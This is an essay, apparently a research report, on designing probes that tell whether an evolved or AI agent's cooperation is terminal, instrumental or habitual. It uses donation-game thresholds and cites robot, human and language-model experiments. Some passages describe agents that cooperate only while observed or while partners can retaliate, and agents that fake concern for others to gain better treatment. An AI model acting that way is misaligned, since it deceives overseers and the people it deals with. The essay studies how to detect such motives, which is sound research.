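# Testing Whether an Evolved Agent's Cooperation Is Terminal or Instrumental

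## What the question means for an evolved agent

An evolved agent is a program or robot whose behaviour develops through repeated rounds of scoring, copying and random mutation instead of being written by hand. Such agents often end up helping one another, but they can do so for different reasons. Their cooperation is terminal if they help because they value their partner's welfare, or cooperating, for its own sake, and instrumental if they help because they expect it to lead to something else they value, such as returned help or safety from punishment.

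Imagine two agents, A and B, from the same evolutionary run. Each divides a resource with a partner who can return a favour or retaliate, and both divide it fairly in all ten thousand rounds. A shares because it values the partner's gain in itself, while B shares because partners stop sharing with agents that cheat them. The operator then gives both agents a new job in which the partner cannot retaliate, perhaps because the two will never meet again. A still divides the resource fairly, but B no longer has a reason to share and takes everything. The operator could not have predicted this difference from the logs of the first job, because A and B had acted identically.

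An agent's selection environment is the set of conditions under which the run scored and copied its ancestors, and hardly anyone deploys an agent into an exact copy of it. Deployment changes how long a relationship lasts, who is watching and what a partner can do in return, and B's good conduct depends on all three. An operator who can guarantee repeated dealings may be content with B, but will think to guarantee them only if they know that the agent is a B. Finding out which kind of agent it is requires a probe, a test situation in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

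Cooperation may also be habitual, triggered by familiar cues without the agent representing either its partner's welfare or a later return. An agent C might share whenever its partner shows a green light, because green partners were the ones worth sharing with in the selection environment. Whether C shares in the new job depends on the colour of the light. Real agents may also combine some concern for the partner and some interest in the return with a good deal of habit.

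### Selection's reason and the agent's reason

An evolved agent's cooperation has two explanations, and both can be true. Cooperation evolved because helping raised the scores of the agent's ancestors, while the agent's own reason for helping is whatever internal state produces the behavior now. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) makes the same distinction for open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of converging on one target. It separates the "explicit incentives" that drive the search from the "agent incentives" that the resulting agents in effect pursue, and gives human desire as an example. Hunger spread because eating kept our ancestors alive, but a hungry person wants food, not reproductive success. When the environment changes, acting on such desires can stop serving survival and reproduction. The paper notes that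 in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

An agent can cooperate out of real concern for others even if cooperation evolved because it benefited the cooperator. The evolutionary explanation therefore doesn't show that the agent cooperates for its own benefit. Philosophers make this point by distinguishing two senses of altruism. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) calls a behaviour evolutionarily altruistic if it lowers the inclusive fitness of the organism that performs it (roughly, how many copies of its genes later generations carry) and raises that of another. It calls a behaviour psychologically altruistic if an ultimate desire for another's well-being motivates it. Neither implies the other. A plant can be evolutionarily altruistic without having a mind, and a mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's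 sake is psychologically altruistic even though her care helps to spread her own genes.

Stich also gives a usable account of "ultimate" desires, which correspond to "terminal" ones here. In practical reasoning, a desire and a belief together produce a further desire. For example, an agent that wants help tomorrow and believes that sharing today will bring it comes to want to share. The desire to share is instrumental because the agent has it only as a result of that reasoning. Such chains of reasoning must start somewhere, or they would be circular or go back forever, and the desires at the start are the ultimate ones.

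One might try to infer the agent's reason for cooperating by asking which motive selection was likely to produce. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried this for human parents in their book *Unto Others* (1998). They compared a parent who cares about the child as an end with a parent who cares only about its own pleasure and pain but feels bad when the child does badly. They also allowed for a parent with both motives. They saw no reason to think that either design was harder to evolve or took more energy to run, but they argued that caring about the child as an end is more reliable. The pleasure-seeking parent has to believe something like "if I help my child, I will stop feeling bad", which a parent who cares about the child as an end does not. If helping fails to bring relief, a pleasure-seeking parent that learns from experience will lose confidence in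 that belief and be less inclined to help next time.

Stich finds this argument powerful but rejects it. Cognitive science describes belief-like states that evidence hardly changes. Speakers may describe the grammatical rules they follow quite wrongly and still follow them. Young children's built-in assumptions about physical objects still affect performance in adults who have learned better physics. If selection produced a state of this kind linking helping with relief, the selfish parent would be as dependable as the caring one, and selection would not favor either. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open the possibility that parents are selfish. A later paper, *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, reexamines the arguments in light of his challenges.

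Stich's objection matters in practice for anyone testing an artificial agent. An agent could have a fixed expectation of return that no experience revises. Its cooperation would be instrumental by definition, yet it would keep helping despite clear evidence that helping no longer brought a return. Even full knowledge of the selection environment would not reveal this, because the same history could have produced an agent whose cooperation is terminal.

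### When an agent has a motive at all

In their reliability argument, Sober and Wilson assume an organism that has beliefs and learns from disappointment. Many evolved agents do neither. The question of whether cooperation is terminal or instrumental applies only to an agent that internally represents what will happen to its partner, or to itself, if it helps, and whose choice depends on that representation. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly speak of agent incentives only for agents that can themselves learn.

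An experiment with small robots in Lausanne shows how far cooperation can go without this. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), by the roboticist Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller, describes ten wheeled robots, each the size of a sugar cube, that moved about a square arena containing small and large tokens. One robot could push a small token alone, but a large token needed at least two. Pushing a small token to the white wall earned one point of fitness for the robot that pushed it, while pushing a large token there earned one point for every robot in the group. The genomes of the highest-scoring robots were recombined and slightly mutated to produce the next generation.

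When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to push them jointly in all 20 repetitions. When it held both sizes, the outcome depended on kinship. A large token earned the robot pushing it the same single point as a small one and was harder to move, so groups of unrelated robots specialised in small tokens. Groups of clones, ten robots with one genome, mostly pushed large tokens, even though this lowered their individual scores. Selection favoured this because nine of the ten points from a large token went to other robots, which in a clonal group had the same genome.

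Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on simulated foraging robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. The rule, from evolutionary biology, holds that a helping behaviour spreads when the genetic relatedness of the two parties, multiplied by the benefit to the recipient, exceeds the cost to the helper. The robots' readiness to behave altruistically depended on all three factors. This explains about as fully as one could ask why selection favoured altruism, but it doesn't describe what a robot wants.

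It is probably meaningless to ask whether the clones cared about one another. Each token-pushing robot had a controller of fewer than 15 neurons, and the connections between them did not change during its life. Its sensors registered nearby objects and the colours of the walls. It could not sense how another robot was scoring, and with fixed connections it could not learn that favours are returned. If one of the three labels fits, it is habitual cooperation. Biologists call the clones altruistic, but Floreano and Keller define altruism by fitness alone, as helping that lowers the helper's direct fitness. Cooperation, in their terms, raises the direct fitness of both parties.

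The same caution applies to behaviour that looks selfish. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, populations of 100 simulated robots without memory evolved for 500 generations. Robots that always met a clone of themselves came to help at a high rate. Robots that met random partners ended up helping less often than they did by accident when the experimenters made the partner invisible, so they were avoiding helping. Without memory, they could not keep track of who had helped them, even though an observer might read calculation or ill will into their behaviour.

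A small network does not rule out representation, however. In another Lausanne experiment, robots with limited battery life had to return to a charging area. After 200 generations, the best of them explored widely and returned with about 10 per cent of their charge left. Floreano and Keller report that these robots had evolved an internal representation that combined location with battery level, and they compare it to the "place cells" in a rat's brain. One therefore has to look at what a particular agent represents. To have a motive for cooperating, it would need to represent what its helping leads to.

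### The donation game

A robot's motives are hard to infer from its behavior in an arena full of tokens, because many other things affect what it does. Most of the reasoning about cooperation uses a much simpler situation, the donation game. Each player chooses whether to help its partner, at a cost c to itself and a larger benefit b to the partner. If both players help, each ends with b − c. If only one helps, the helper ends with −c and the other with b. If neither helps, both get nothing. The cost-to-benefit ratio, r = c/b, is how much the helper gives up per unit of benefit to its partner.

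Let c be 1 and b be 3, so r is one third. Two players who help each other finish with 2 each, whereas they would finish with 0 if neither helped. Yet in a single round each player does better by keeping its 1, whatever the other does. A player who cares only about its own total and will never meet the partner again has no reason to help.

Repetition and reputation can give a player a reason to cooperate. Hendrycks (2023) describes these two standard routes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In direct reciprocity, the recipient of help later returns it, which requires the same two individuals to meet more than once. In indirect reciprocity, a reputation for helping makes others more willing to help that individual. Either way, the player gives up 1 now and may receive 3 later.

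Reciprocity is a pattern in who helps whom, and more than one motive can produce it. Hendrycks notes that it needs no explicit calculation and can come from a cultural expectation, a genetic disposition or a learned habit. An agent that helps those who have helped it may be an instrumental cooperator that calculates its returns, a habitual cooperator following a simple rule that happens to bring returns, or a terminal cooperator that has come to value the partners who treat it well.

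Two terms from the study of learning agents help distinguish terminal from instrumental cooperation. Reward is what the agent gets from a single step, and value is the total reward it expects from a state onward. Suppose an agent can help its partner in round one, and the partner will return the help in round two, the last round. Helping brings a reward of −1 but leads to a state with a value of 3. Refusing brings 0 and leads to a state with a value of 0. An instrumental cooperator accepts the immediate loss because the next state has a higher value. For a terminal cooperator, the partner's gain is part of the reward. If helping gives the partner 3 units and the agent counts each as half a unit of its own, helping yields an immediate reward of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent would help even without a second round. The next section gives a short formula for how much concern for the partner, or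 how much expected return, is enough to make the agent help.

In an evolutionary run, the experimenter uses the score to decide which genomes to copy, and the agent may never receive any signal of it. The score is neither reward nor value in this sense. Reward here means whatever the agent's own machinery treats as a gain. Treating the score as the agent's reward would again confuse why a behavior was selected with why the agent does it.

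### Where the question comes from in AI

The question matters little for evolved robots that push tokens. It matters more because some researchers want to reach general AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as people, by a process that resembles evolution. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed "AI-generating algorithms" as an alternative to building general AI piece by piece. Such an algorithm would learn as much as possible for itself, including the network's architecture, the learning algorithm inside it, and the environments in which agents learn. Clune argues that this can work because Darwinian evolution produced the human mind. The approach need not be evolutionary, he says, because gradient-based methods could also drive the outer search. But he warns that a researcher who copied nature's competitive, "red in tooth and claw" conditions might get an AI with human vices, including deception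 and cunning, because such traits help an agent succeed in that kind of world. This could happen without the researcher intending it or noticing that the incentives encourage it.

That warning applies to agents A and B. In a competitive world with watchful partners, B earns as much as A, and it earns more if it also exploits the occasional partner who is not watching.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection can also act on AI agents outside simulated worlds. Companies and governments keep and copy the agents that serve them best against their rivals, and he expects this competition to favour agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He argues that reciprocity would protect humans only while they have something to offer. People cooperate with each other but seldom with ravens, because ravens give them little in return. In terms of the donation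 game, an agent would give up as much as before to help humans, while the benefit it got back would shrink towards zero.

This argument rests on general principles without experimental evidence, and its step about reciprocity applies only to instrumental cooperation. An agent that valued human welfare for its own sake would not need anything in return. Hendrycks answers that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. But this is a claim about which agents will spread, and it does not address what a given agent would do when tested. His remedies also include carefully designing agents' intrinsic motivations, which presupposes that an AI can have motives worth designing.

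A more hopeful view is that open-ended systems of many interacting agents will settle into stable, beneficial cooperation without anyone imposing it. Ecoffet and colleagues mention some considerations that could support this view. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, though this is weak support for cooperation that arises unaided, since people chose which animals would breed. Humans evolved under selection only for survival and reproduction, yet came to pursue justice and the flourishing of others, often reproducing less as a result. If moral truths exist and reason can find them, which philosophers dispute, evolved agents might also converge on them. None of this amounts to a prediction, and the three researchers say they have few confident recommendations to offer.

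*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended AI agents, rejects the hopeful view. It argues that coordination is not evidence of reliable self-regulation or safety, and that what agents do in controlled settings may not carry over to long-running and weakly constrained ones, where collective dynamics can also amplify failures. The paper presents no experiment in which emergent cooperation broke down after agents were released, so its argument is a caution about what one may infer. The caution is sound, because a controlled setting usually provides repeated meetings, partners who can respond in kind and an experimenter who is watching, and B would behave well for as long as that setting lasted.

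## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Suppose an agent has helped its partner in every round, but refuses when an experimenter tells it that the next round is the last. A sceptic concludes that it only ever helped for the return. A more charitable observer concludes that it cares about its partner, but not enough to make this sacrifice. If it had helped, the charitable observer would have attributed that to concern for the partner, and the sceptic to habit. Since both can explain either outcome, the test doesn't help decide between their explanations.

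Researchers would do better to state what each explanation predicts before running the test. A selfish agent helps when it gains by helping, and a caring agent refuses when it would have to give up too much, so it is wrong to predict simply that a caring agent helps and a selfish one doesn't. A usable prediction has to state how much each agent would give up before it stopped helping, and the donation game is simple enough to calculate this.

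### One threshold, two causes

The agent repeatedly plays the donation game with a partner that uses GRIM, a strategy that helps until the agent refuses once and then never helps again. How much payoff can the agent lose each time it helps before it prefers to refuse?

The answer depends on two quantities. The concern weight, α, is how much the agent values one unit of its partner's payoff relative to one unit of its own. The continuation weight, δ, is how much the agent values one unit of payoff in the next round relative to one unit now. It equals the agent's patience, d, multiplied by the probability, q, that another round follows. An agent with d = 0.6 values a unit in the next round at 0.6 if that round is certain (q = 1) and at 0.3 if it has an even chance of happening (q = 0.5).

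The derivation that follows is this text's own calculation. If the agent keeps helping, both players earn b − c in every round, which is worth (1 + α)(b − c) to the agent. Each later round counts δ times as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth (1 + α)(b − c)/(1 − δ). If the agent refuses now, it collects b while its partner pays c and gets nothing. That is worth b − αc, and no further help follows in either direction. Helping is at least as good as refusing when

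(1 + α)(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − αc.

Dividing both sides by b, writing r for c/b and rearranging gives

r ≤ (α + δ)/(1 + αδ).

The right-hand side is the agent's threshold, the highest cost-benefit ratio at which it will still help. (An agent with α above r would go on helping even after its partner had stopped, but it never wants to refuse in the first place, so the threshold still holds.)

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, published an equivalent condition for how likely another round must be for GRIM to keep two genetically related players cooperating. They note that relatedness in their model can be read as a degree of altruism. Solving their condition for the cost-benefit ratio gives the threshold above. In two familiar special cases, an agent helps up to r = δ if it has no concern for the other player and up to r = α if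 there are no future rounds.

Concern (α) and patience (δ) enter the formula symmetrically, so swapping their values leaves the threshold unchanged. An experimenter who measures a single threshold, however precisely, can determine only a combination of the two.

The continuation weight also reflects what the agent believes about its partner. If the agent thinks that a refusal will end the partner's help with probability p, and that otherwise the partner will keep helping regardless, the same algebra holds with pδ in place of δ. An agent that doubts it will be punished therefore looks just like an impatient one.

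Beliefs can matter even when there is only one round. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies the prisoner's dilemma, the wider family of games in which each player does better by refusing but both do better if both cooperate. As above, the players value their own payoff plus α times their partner's, but they do not know each other's α. Where the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about the population can support either full cooperation or none. A player may therefore refuse because it expects its partner to refuse, however much it cares about the partner. The donation game is a good choice for probes because it avoids this problem in a single round, where helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b whatever the partner does.

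The formula also assumes that the partner will carry out its threat to stop cooperating. A partner that cares enough about the agent won't. Zhang and colleagues found that this can undermine cooperation when one player gives up less by helping than the other does. That player helps unconditionally, so the other has no reason to help. In their evolutionary simulations without mutation, with 200 islands of ten individuals each, the rate of cooperation fell from 0.7 to 0.2 as relatedness rose from 0 to 0.2, and then climbed slowly back to 0.5. An experimenter who lets two evolved agents play each other may therefore be measuring the partner's motives along with the agent's. A scripted partner that always follows GRIM avoids this problem.

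### Four agents that look alike

The next example uses four new agents, unrelated to the A, B and C who divided resources earlier. A is selfish, with no concern for its partner (α = 0) and a patience of d = 0.6. B has a concern weight of α = 0.6 and no patience (d = 0). C has some of each, with α = 0.3 and d = 0.366. D acts from habit and helps any familiar-looking partner whenever r is at most 0.60.

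| Agent | α | d | Threshold at q = 1 | Threshold at q = 0.5 | Threshold at q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, instrumental | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B, terminal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C, mixed | 0.3 | 0.366 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| D, habitual | – | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When another round is certain, all four will give up at most 0.60 to help, so further observation under those conditions would not distinguish them. Making another round less likely would distinguish A, B and C. A's threshold falls in proportion to q. B's stays at 0.60 because B doesn't care about the future. C's falls only to 0.30, the level that its concern alone supports.

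Two measurements are enough to recover both weights for an agent of this type. The threshold at q = 0 is α, and the threshold at q = 1 then gives the patience, d. For C, d is (0.60 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.366. But the same procedure applied to D yields α = 0.6 and d = 0, so the experimenter would wrongly report a caring agent even though the formula fits D perfectly.

Research on people suggests one way an agent that fits D could arise. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) reviews the "social heuristics" hypothesis that people who decide intuitively in a one-off game play as if it were the repeated version they know from life. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) describes an experiment that fits this hypothesis. People who had first played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that favoured cooperation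 were more generous in later one-off games than people whose payoffs had favoured defection. Gęsiarz and Crockett are careful about calling this a habit, since laboratory habits usually attach to one action in one situation and spread very little. Still, an agent whose ancestors almost always met their partners again could easily carry a price rule from that world into one where it makes no sense.

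They also separate learned habits from inborn, "Pavlovian" responses. An evolved robot whose connections never change during its life can have only inborn responses, while one that learns may also acquire habits. This report counts both as habitual cooperation because neither responds to the predicted consequences of the act, which is the property the tests below rely on.

### Varying the price of helping

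If an experimenter tests all four agents only at q = 0 and r = 0.45, B and D help, while A and C refuse. Recording only "helped" or "refused" would group C with A, although C values each unit of its partner's payoff at 0.3 units of its own. At r = 0.20, C helps and A still refuses. A refusal therefore shows that the agent's concern for its partner is below the r tested, and only refusals at values of r down to nearly zero suggest that it has no concern.

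It is just as easy to read too much into help at q = 0. Varying how much the agent must give up to help won't separate D from B, because D's habit includes a limit on that sacrifice. It will reveal cruder habits, such as helping whatever the sacrifice or always giving the same amount.

Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, found both kinds of response in people. They gave each of 308 online participants ten cents and asked how much to pass to an anonymous partner who had the same choice. They multiplied the amount passed by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, which corresponds to values of r from 0.5 down to 0.1. Each person decided once, at one multiplier. Across all multipliers, about 52 per cent gave everything, 22 per cent gave nothing and 19 per cent gave exactly half. At higher multipliers, fewer people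 gave nothing and more gave everything, but the share who gave half did not detectably change.

Those who gave half seem to have been applying a rule. When asked why, about a quarter mentioned fairness, although giving half does not generally equalise payoffs in this game. Others expected their partner to give half, or were unsure what the partner would do. But Capraro and colleagues concede that the people who gave everything may also have followed a rule, since "give it all" and careful concern for the total payoff would lead to the same choice. A response to price is evidence that something in the agent weighs costs against benefits, but it doesn't show whose benefits.

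Their design also could not show whether each person has a fixed threshold or simply becomes more likely to help as the price falls. Testing this would require asking the same person at several prices, and people's earlier answers affect their later ones. Reuben and Suetens partly worked around this problem for a different comparison. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, they observed the same individuals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both when more rounds would follow and when none would. After controlling for what the individuals expected of their partners, they concluded that the most common motive for cooperating was strategic. The problem largely disappears with an artificial agent, because the experimenter can save its complete state, offer one price, and restore that state before offering another, so that the agent responds to each price as if it were the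 first.

### Six changes and what to expect from them

Removing future interactions is only one way to break the connection between helping and its return. The table lists six changes and the predicted response to each from an agent with only one of the three kinds of motive. The predictions apply when the agent can perceive the change, the experimenter makes one change at a time, and helping in the original game requires a sacrifice below the agent's threshold. For the last three changes, the experimenter must change the causal relationships in the environment.

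| Change | Terminal | Instrumental | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No future: this is the last round | Keeps helping | Stops, unless others may hear of it and reward or punish it | Keeps helping if the situation looks familiar |
| No observers | Keeps helping | Stops if it helped for reputation or to escape punishment by others; keeps helping if the partner itself returns help | Keeps helping, unless an onlooker was the cue |
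| Powerless partner: it can neither return help nor retaliate | Keeps helping | Stops, unless others may reward or punish it | Keeps helping, unless signs of power were the cue |
| Returned help guaranteed: the partner helps whatever the agent does | Keeps helping | Stops, since its own help no longer earns anything | Keeps helping |
| Help no longer reaches the partner, but still earns a return | Stops, unless it values the act of cooperating | Keeps helping | Keeps helping |
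| A new and cheaper way to help | Switches once it knows what the new action does | Switches only if the new action earns the same return | Stays with the old action |

An instrumental agent can pass several of these tests. One that helps for its reputation has no reason to stop when it will never meet this partner again, and one that expects the partner to repay it has no reason to stop when nobody else is watching. If an agent keeps helping after a single change, that is evidence only that it wasn't helping for the benefit that change removed. A tester who wants to rule out instrumental cooperation has to remove all of these benefits at once, as well as one at a time. Even then, an agent with the unrevisable expectation of reward that Stich described would keep helping.

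Cutting off the partner's gain is useful because it reverses the predictions for A and B. Suppose the agent pays c and the partner receives nothing, but still responds as if it had been helped. The same method then gives a threshold of δ/(1 + αδ). When another round is certain, the threshold is 0.60 for A, 0 for B and 0.33 for C, while D stays at 0.60. If the experimenter also removes future rounds, A, B and C have no motive left to pay, so their thresholds drop to 0, and only D keeps paying.

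This suggests testing the agent twice at q = 0, first with help that reaches the partner and then with help that does not. B's threshold falls from 0.60 to 0 and C's from 0.30 to 0, while A's stays at 0 and D's at 0.60. The drop between the two tests measures concern for the partner, and any threshold that remains in the second test measures habit.

A terminal cooperator that values the act of cooperating might pay for a gesture that benefits no one. People seem to do this. Gęsiarz and Crockett report an experiment in which participants could donate to a charity, while the experimenter adjusted a second donation so that the charity received the same total whatever they gave. Participants still gave away about 20 per cent of their money. Economists call the satisfaction people get from the act of giving a "warm glow". Gęsiarz and Crockett suspect that it may be the same as habit, and they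 compare it with a standard test on rats. Experimenters train rats to press a lever for sweetened water, then make the water repellent by pairing it with nausea. Rats that were trained briefly stop pressing the lever, but rats that were trained for a long time keep pressing it even though they no longer want the water.

The easier way to help may separate the two explanations. An agent that values cooperating (B) should be willing to help in a new way once it understands that this counts as cooperating, whereas a habit (A) is tied to the old cue and the old movement. If the experimenter also ensures that the partner can't trace the new kind of help back to the agent, B should switch to it and A should ignore it.

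### Concern for some partners only

So far α has been a single number, but an agent may care about some partners and not others. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, measured this in people through online experiments in real social networks. They separated generosity to random strangers from the extra generosity shown to friends, and both from giving in the hope of future dealings. Participants gave friends 52 per cent more than strangers. The prospect of future interaction added another 24 per cent, but only when giving increased the total to be shared. Participants favoured friends even when decisions were anonymous, but the further increase appeared only when decisions were not anonymous, as one would expect if the favouritism came from concern and the increase from the prospect of a return.

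An evolved agent might likewise have α = 0.6 for partners like those in its selection environment and α = 0 for everyone else. If it were tested at q = 0 with a stranger, it would look like A. Measuring the threshold separately for familiar and unfamiliar partners would avoid this error. If the threshold at q = 0 stays high only for familiar partners, that suggests either directed concern or a habit triggered by familiar looks. Making the help fail to reach those partners should distinguish the two.

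An agent that cares equally about everyone can also help selectively. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated 10,000 agents that each inherit a weight between 0 and 1 on their partner's payoff and place the remainder on their own. Partners see each other's weights, then play one round of a prisoner's dilemma, each acting rationally according to its own weighted payoffs. Only the unweighted payoffs determine which agents reproduce. All agents start entirely selfish.

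In Salahshour and Couzin's main example, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, while two defectors get 1 each. Cooperation evolved once mutual cooperation gave each player more than 4. The agents responsible cared moderately about their partners. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5, and an agent puts a weight of 0.15 on its partner's payoff and 0.85 on its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4.5 to the agent and exploiting is worth 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, so it cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 and defecting is worth 1, so it defects. Salahshour and Couzin call such agents conditional cooperators.

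This agent weighs its partner's payoff as well as its own when it chooses. An observer would probably mistake it for an instrumental reciprocator, since it helps generous partners and refuses selfish ones. But nobody could repay it in a later round, because there isn't one, and if it gave its partner's payoff zero weight, it would exploit a cooperator. Agents that care about their partner's payoff leave more offspring because partners defect against visibly selfish agents.

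A tester who uses only the donation game could miss this. The two conditions coincide in that game, so in a single round an agent with a fixed weight helps either every partner or none. Such an agent can cooperate conditionally only in games where mutual help is worth more than two separate acts of help. A thorough set of probes should therefore include at least one such game, played against both a partner known to cooperate and one known to defect.

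The model also depends heavily on its assumption that agents see each other's preferences perfectly. Salahshour and Couzin defend this assumption for small groups and for settings with reputations, but acknowledge that uncertainty could change the outcome. If agents can fake altruism, they can get the better treatment that altruists receive without being altruistic. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) traces this way of modelling evolving preferences to Güth and Yaari in 1992, and mentions later work by Heller and Mohlin in which the ability to deceive others about one's preferences evolves alongside the preferences themselves. An agent that evolved under those conditions could show every outward sign of concern and still have an α of zero.

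The agent may also respond to its partner's attitudes toward other agents. Enforcers, one of the preference types in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), refuse to trade with partners that are not altruistic or that do not themselves refuse such partners. An enforcer might refuse a scripted partner because of something in the partner's record that the experimenter hadn't considered.

### Fixing the test before running it

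A probe can change the agent it is meant to measure. If D can learn during the test, its habit of helping may fade after fifty unrewarded rounds, making it look like A. Conversely, if A has no way of knowing that the rules have changed, it will keep helping until it finds out, so in the early rounds it will look like D.

To address the first of these problems, the experimenter has to freeze the agent's learning during the test. In the model in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, players likewise keep their strategies fixed during a game and revise them only on a longer time scale. Freezing a neural network means holding its connection strengths constant. Some networks also carry information from one moment to the next in their activity, so the experimenter has to reset that activity between trials as well. If neither is possible, only the agent's first exposure to each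 probe should count.

Freezing makes the second problem worse because a frozen agent cannot learn a new rule from experience, so it must already understand the signal that marks the change. Experimenters can prepare the agent by first letting it play games of various lengths, with a display that shows the chance of another round. They can then check that it uses the display in a task unrelated to helping. An agent that saves resources when the display indicates a long game and spends them when it indicates the last round has shown that it can take the future into account. If it ignores the display in this task too, its behaviour in the probe is not evidence about its motive.

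Many agents also choose with some randomness, so a single trial is weak evidence. The experimenter should run many copies from the same saved state and record how often they help. With 100 independent trials, the standard error of that rate is at most 5 percentage points, and with 400 it is at most 2.5. However many copies are run, the results are evidence about only one agent. A claim about what a selection environment tends to produce needs agents from many separate evolutionary runs, preferably from different generations. In Salahshour and Couzin's prisoner's dilemma, defectors, conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators displaced one another in cycles, so the typical motive changed over time.

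The experimenter should write down the number of trials and the rule for interpreting them before the first trial. Someone who keeps adding trials until a difference appears will eventually find one by chance, and someone who chooses afterwards how much C must give up to help can make C look either selfish or caring. For the pairing described above, the plan might set the amount given up at 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45, test 400 copies at each, and count an agent as willing to help if more than half of its copies do so. The experimenter would infer concern if the agent is willing at any of these amounts when the help arrives, but unwilling at the same amount when it does not. If the agent is willing in both cases, the experimenter would infer habit or a taste for the act of cooperating. If it is unwilling throughout, the experimenter could conclude only that any concern for this partner is too weak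 to make the agent give up 0.05. Measuring how often this rule gives the wrong answer would require agents whose motives are known.

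## Removing future interactions

An agent that helps only to get help in return has no reason to keep helping when there will be no later rounds. An experimenter can create this situation by letting two agents meet only once, by announcing that the current round is the last of a series, or by lowering the probability of another round in steps. Each method works only if the agent recognizes that there will be no later rounds, so each needs a separate check that the agent has recognized this.

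### Three ways to end the game

In a true one-shot game, the agent decides once about a partner it has never met and will never meet again. No earlier favour or betrayal can influence the choice, and the agent does not need to look ahead. But a one-shot game looks exactly like the first round of a long one. If the agent's ancestors nearly always met their partners again, it may expect more rounds with a new partner.

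An experimenter can announce after round nine that round ten will be the last, then compare the agent's behavior in the two rounds. The partner and surroundings stay the same, and the agent learns only that there will be no round eleven. However, after nine rounds of mutual help, the agent may keep helping this partner out of habit.

If the ending is known, backward induction (reasoning from the last round to the first) can also end cooperation long before the game does. Suppose two selfish players know they will play ten rounds. Neither can gain by helping in round ten, so both will refuse. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so neither gains by helping then either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. A selfish agent may therefore refuse from the start, or only near the end if it looks just two or three rounds ahead.

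A scripted GRIM partner, which keeps helping through round ten unless the agent refuses, prevents this unravelling because the agent's help in round nine still earns the partner's help in round ten. A selfish agent that knows the script, and whose patience d exceeds the cost-benefit ratio r, helps for nine rounds and refuses in the tenth, so the experimenter knows which round to check.

Lowering the probability of another round, q, in steps takes more trials but gives more information. A selfish agent facing GRIM helps as long as q is at least r/d. Agent A from the last section is selfish and has a patience, d, of 0.6, so it stops helping below q = 0.25 when r is 0.15, below 0.50 when r is 0.30 and below 0.75 when r is 0.45. Agent C, which has some concern and some patience, would help at any q when r is 0.15 or 0.30, and would stop below about q = 0.47 when r is 0.45. A refusal in a single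 last round could have many causes, but few of them would produce a threshold that rises in proportion to r, as A's does. The method requires an agent that can use probabilities, and the series should still end at q = 0.

### A control without a partner

Planting a crop can be the task, unrelated to helping, that tests whether the agent has understood the signal. Suppose the agent can spend 1 unit to plant a crop that yields 4 units in the next round, without affecting any partner's payoff. A and C both plant while another round is certain, and both should stop in the last round, when the crop can no longer ripen. If an agent still plants in the last round, it has not registered the ending, and its behaviour towards its partner is not evidence about its motive.

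| Planting in the last round | Helping in the last round | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | The agent helped for a later return, or its concern is too weak for this sacrifice |
| Stops | Continues | Something other than a later return is enough to make it help |
| Continues | Continues | It has not registered the ending, so the probe is void |
| Continues | Stops | Something else changed how it treats its partner, so the probe is void |

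The experimenter should signal the ending the same way in both tasks and give the tasks to copies of the agent restored from the same saved state. Otherwise the agent might notice the ending in one task and miss it in the other.

An agent like B, with strong concern and no patience, never plants, even when another round is certain. The tester can check that it understands planting by offering a crop that ripens at once. If it plants that crop and ignores the slower one, it is indifferent to its own later gains, so it can't be helping in order to get help in later rounds.

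### Language models with a shrinking future

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied the likelihood of future interactions for language models from OpenAI and Google. These models are trained, not evolved. Selection in the tournaments changed the mix of players but not the models themselves. After each phase, strategies with above-average scores tended to gain copies and weaker ones tended to lose them.

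Each main tournament had five phases and 24 agents, and started with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The classic strategies included GRIM and tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Every agent played every other, making 276 matches per phase. The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. The models' prompt included this probability, the history of the current match and an instruction to maximise their total score.

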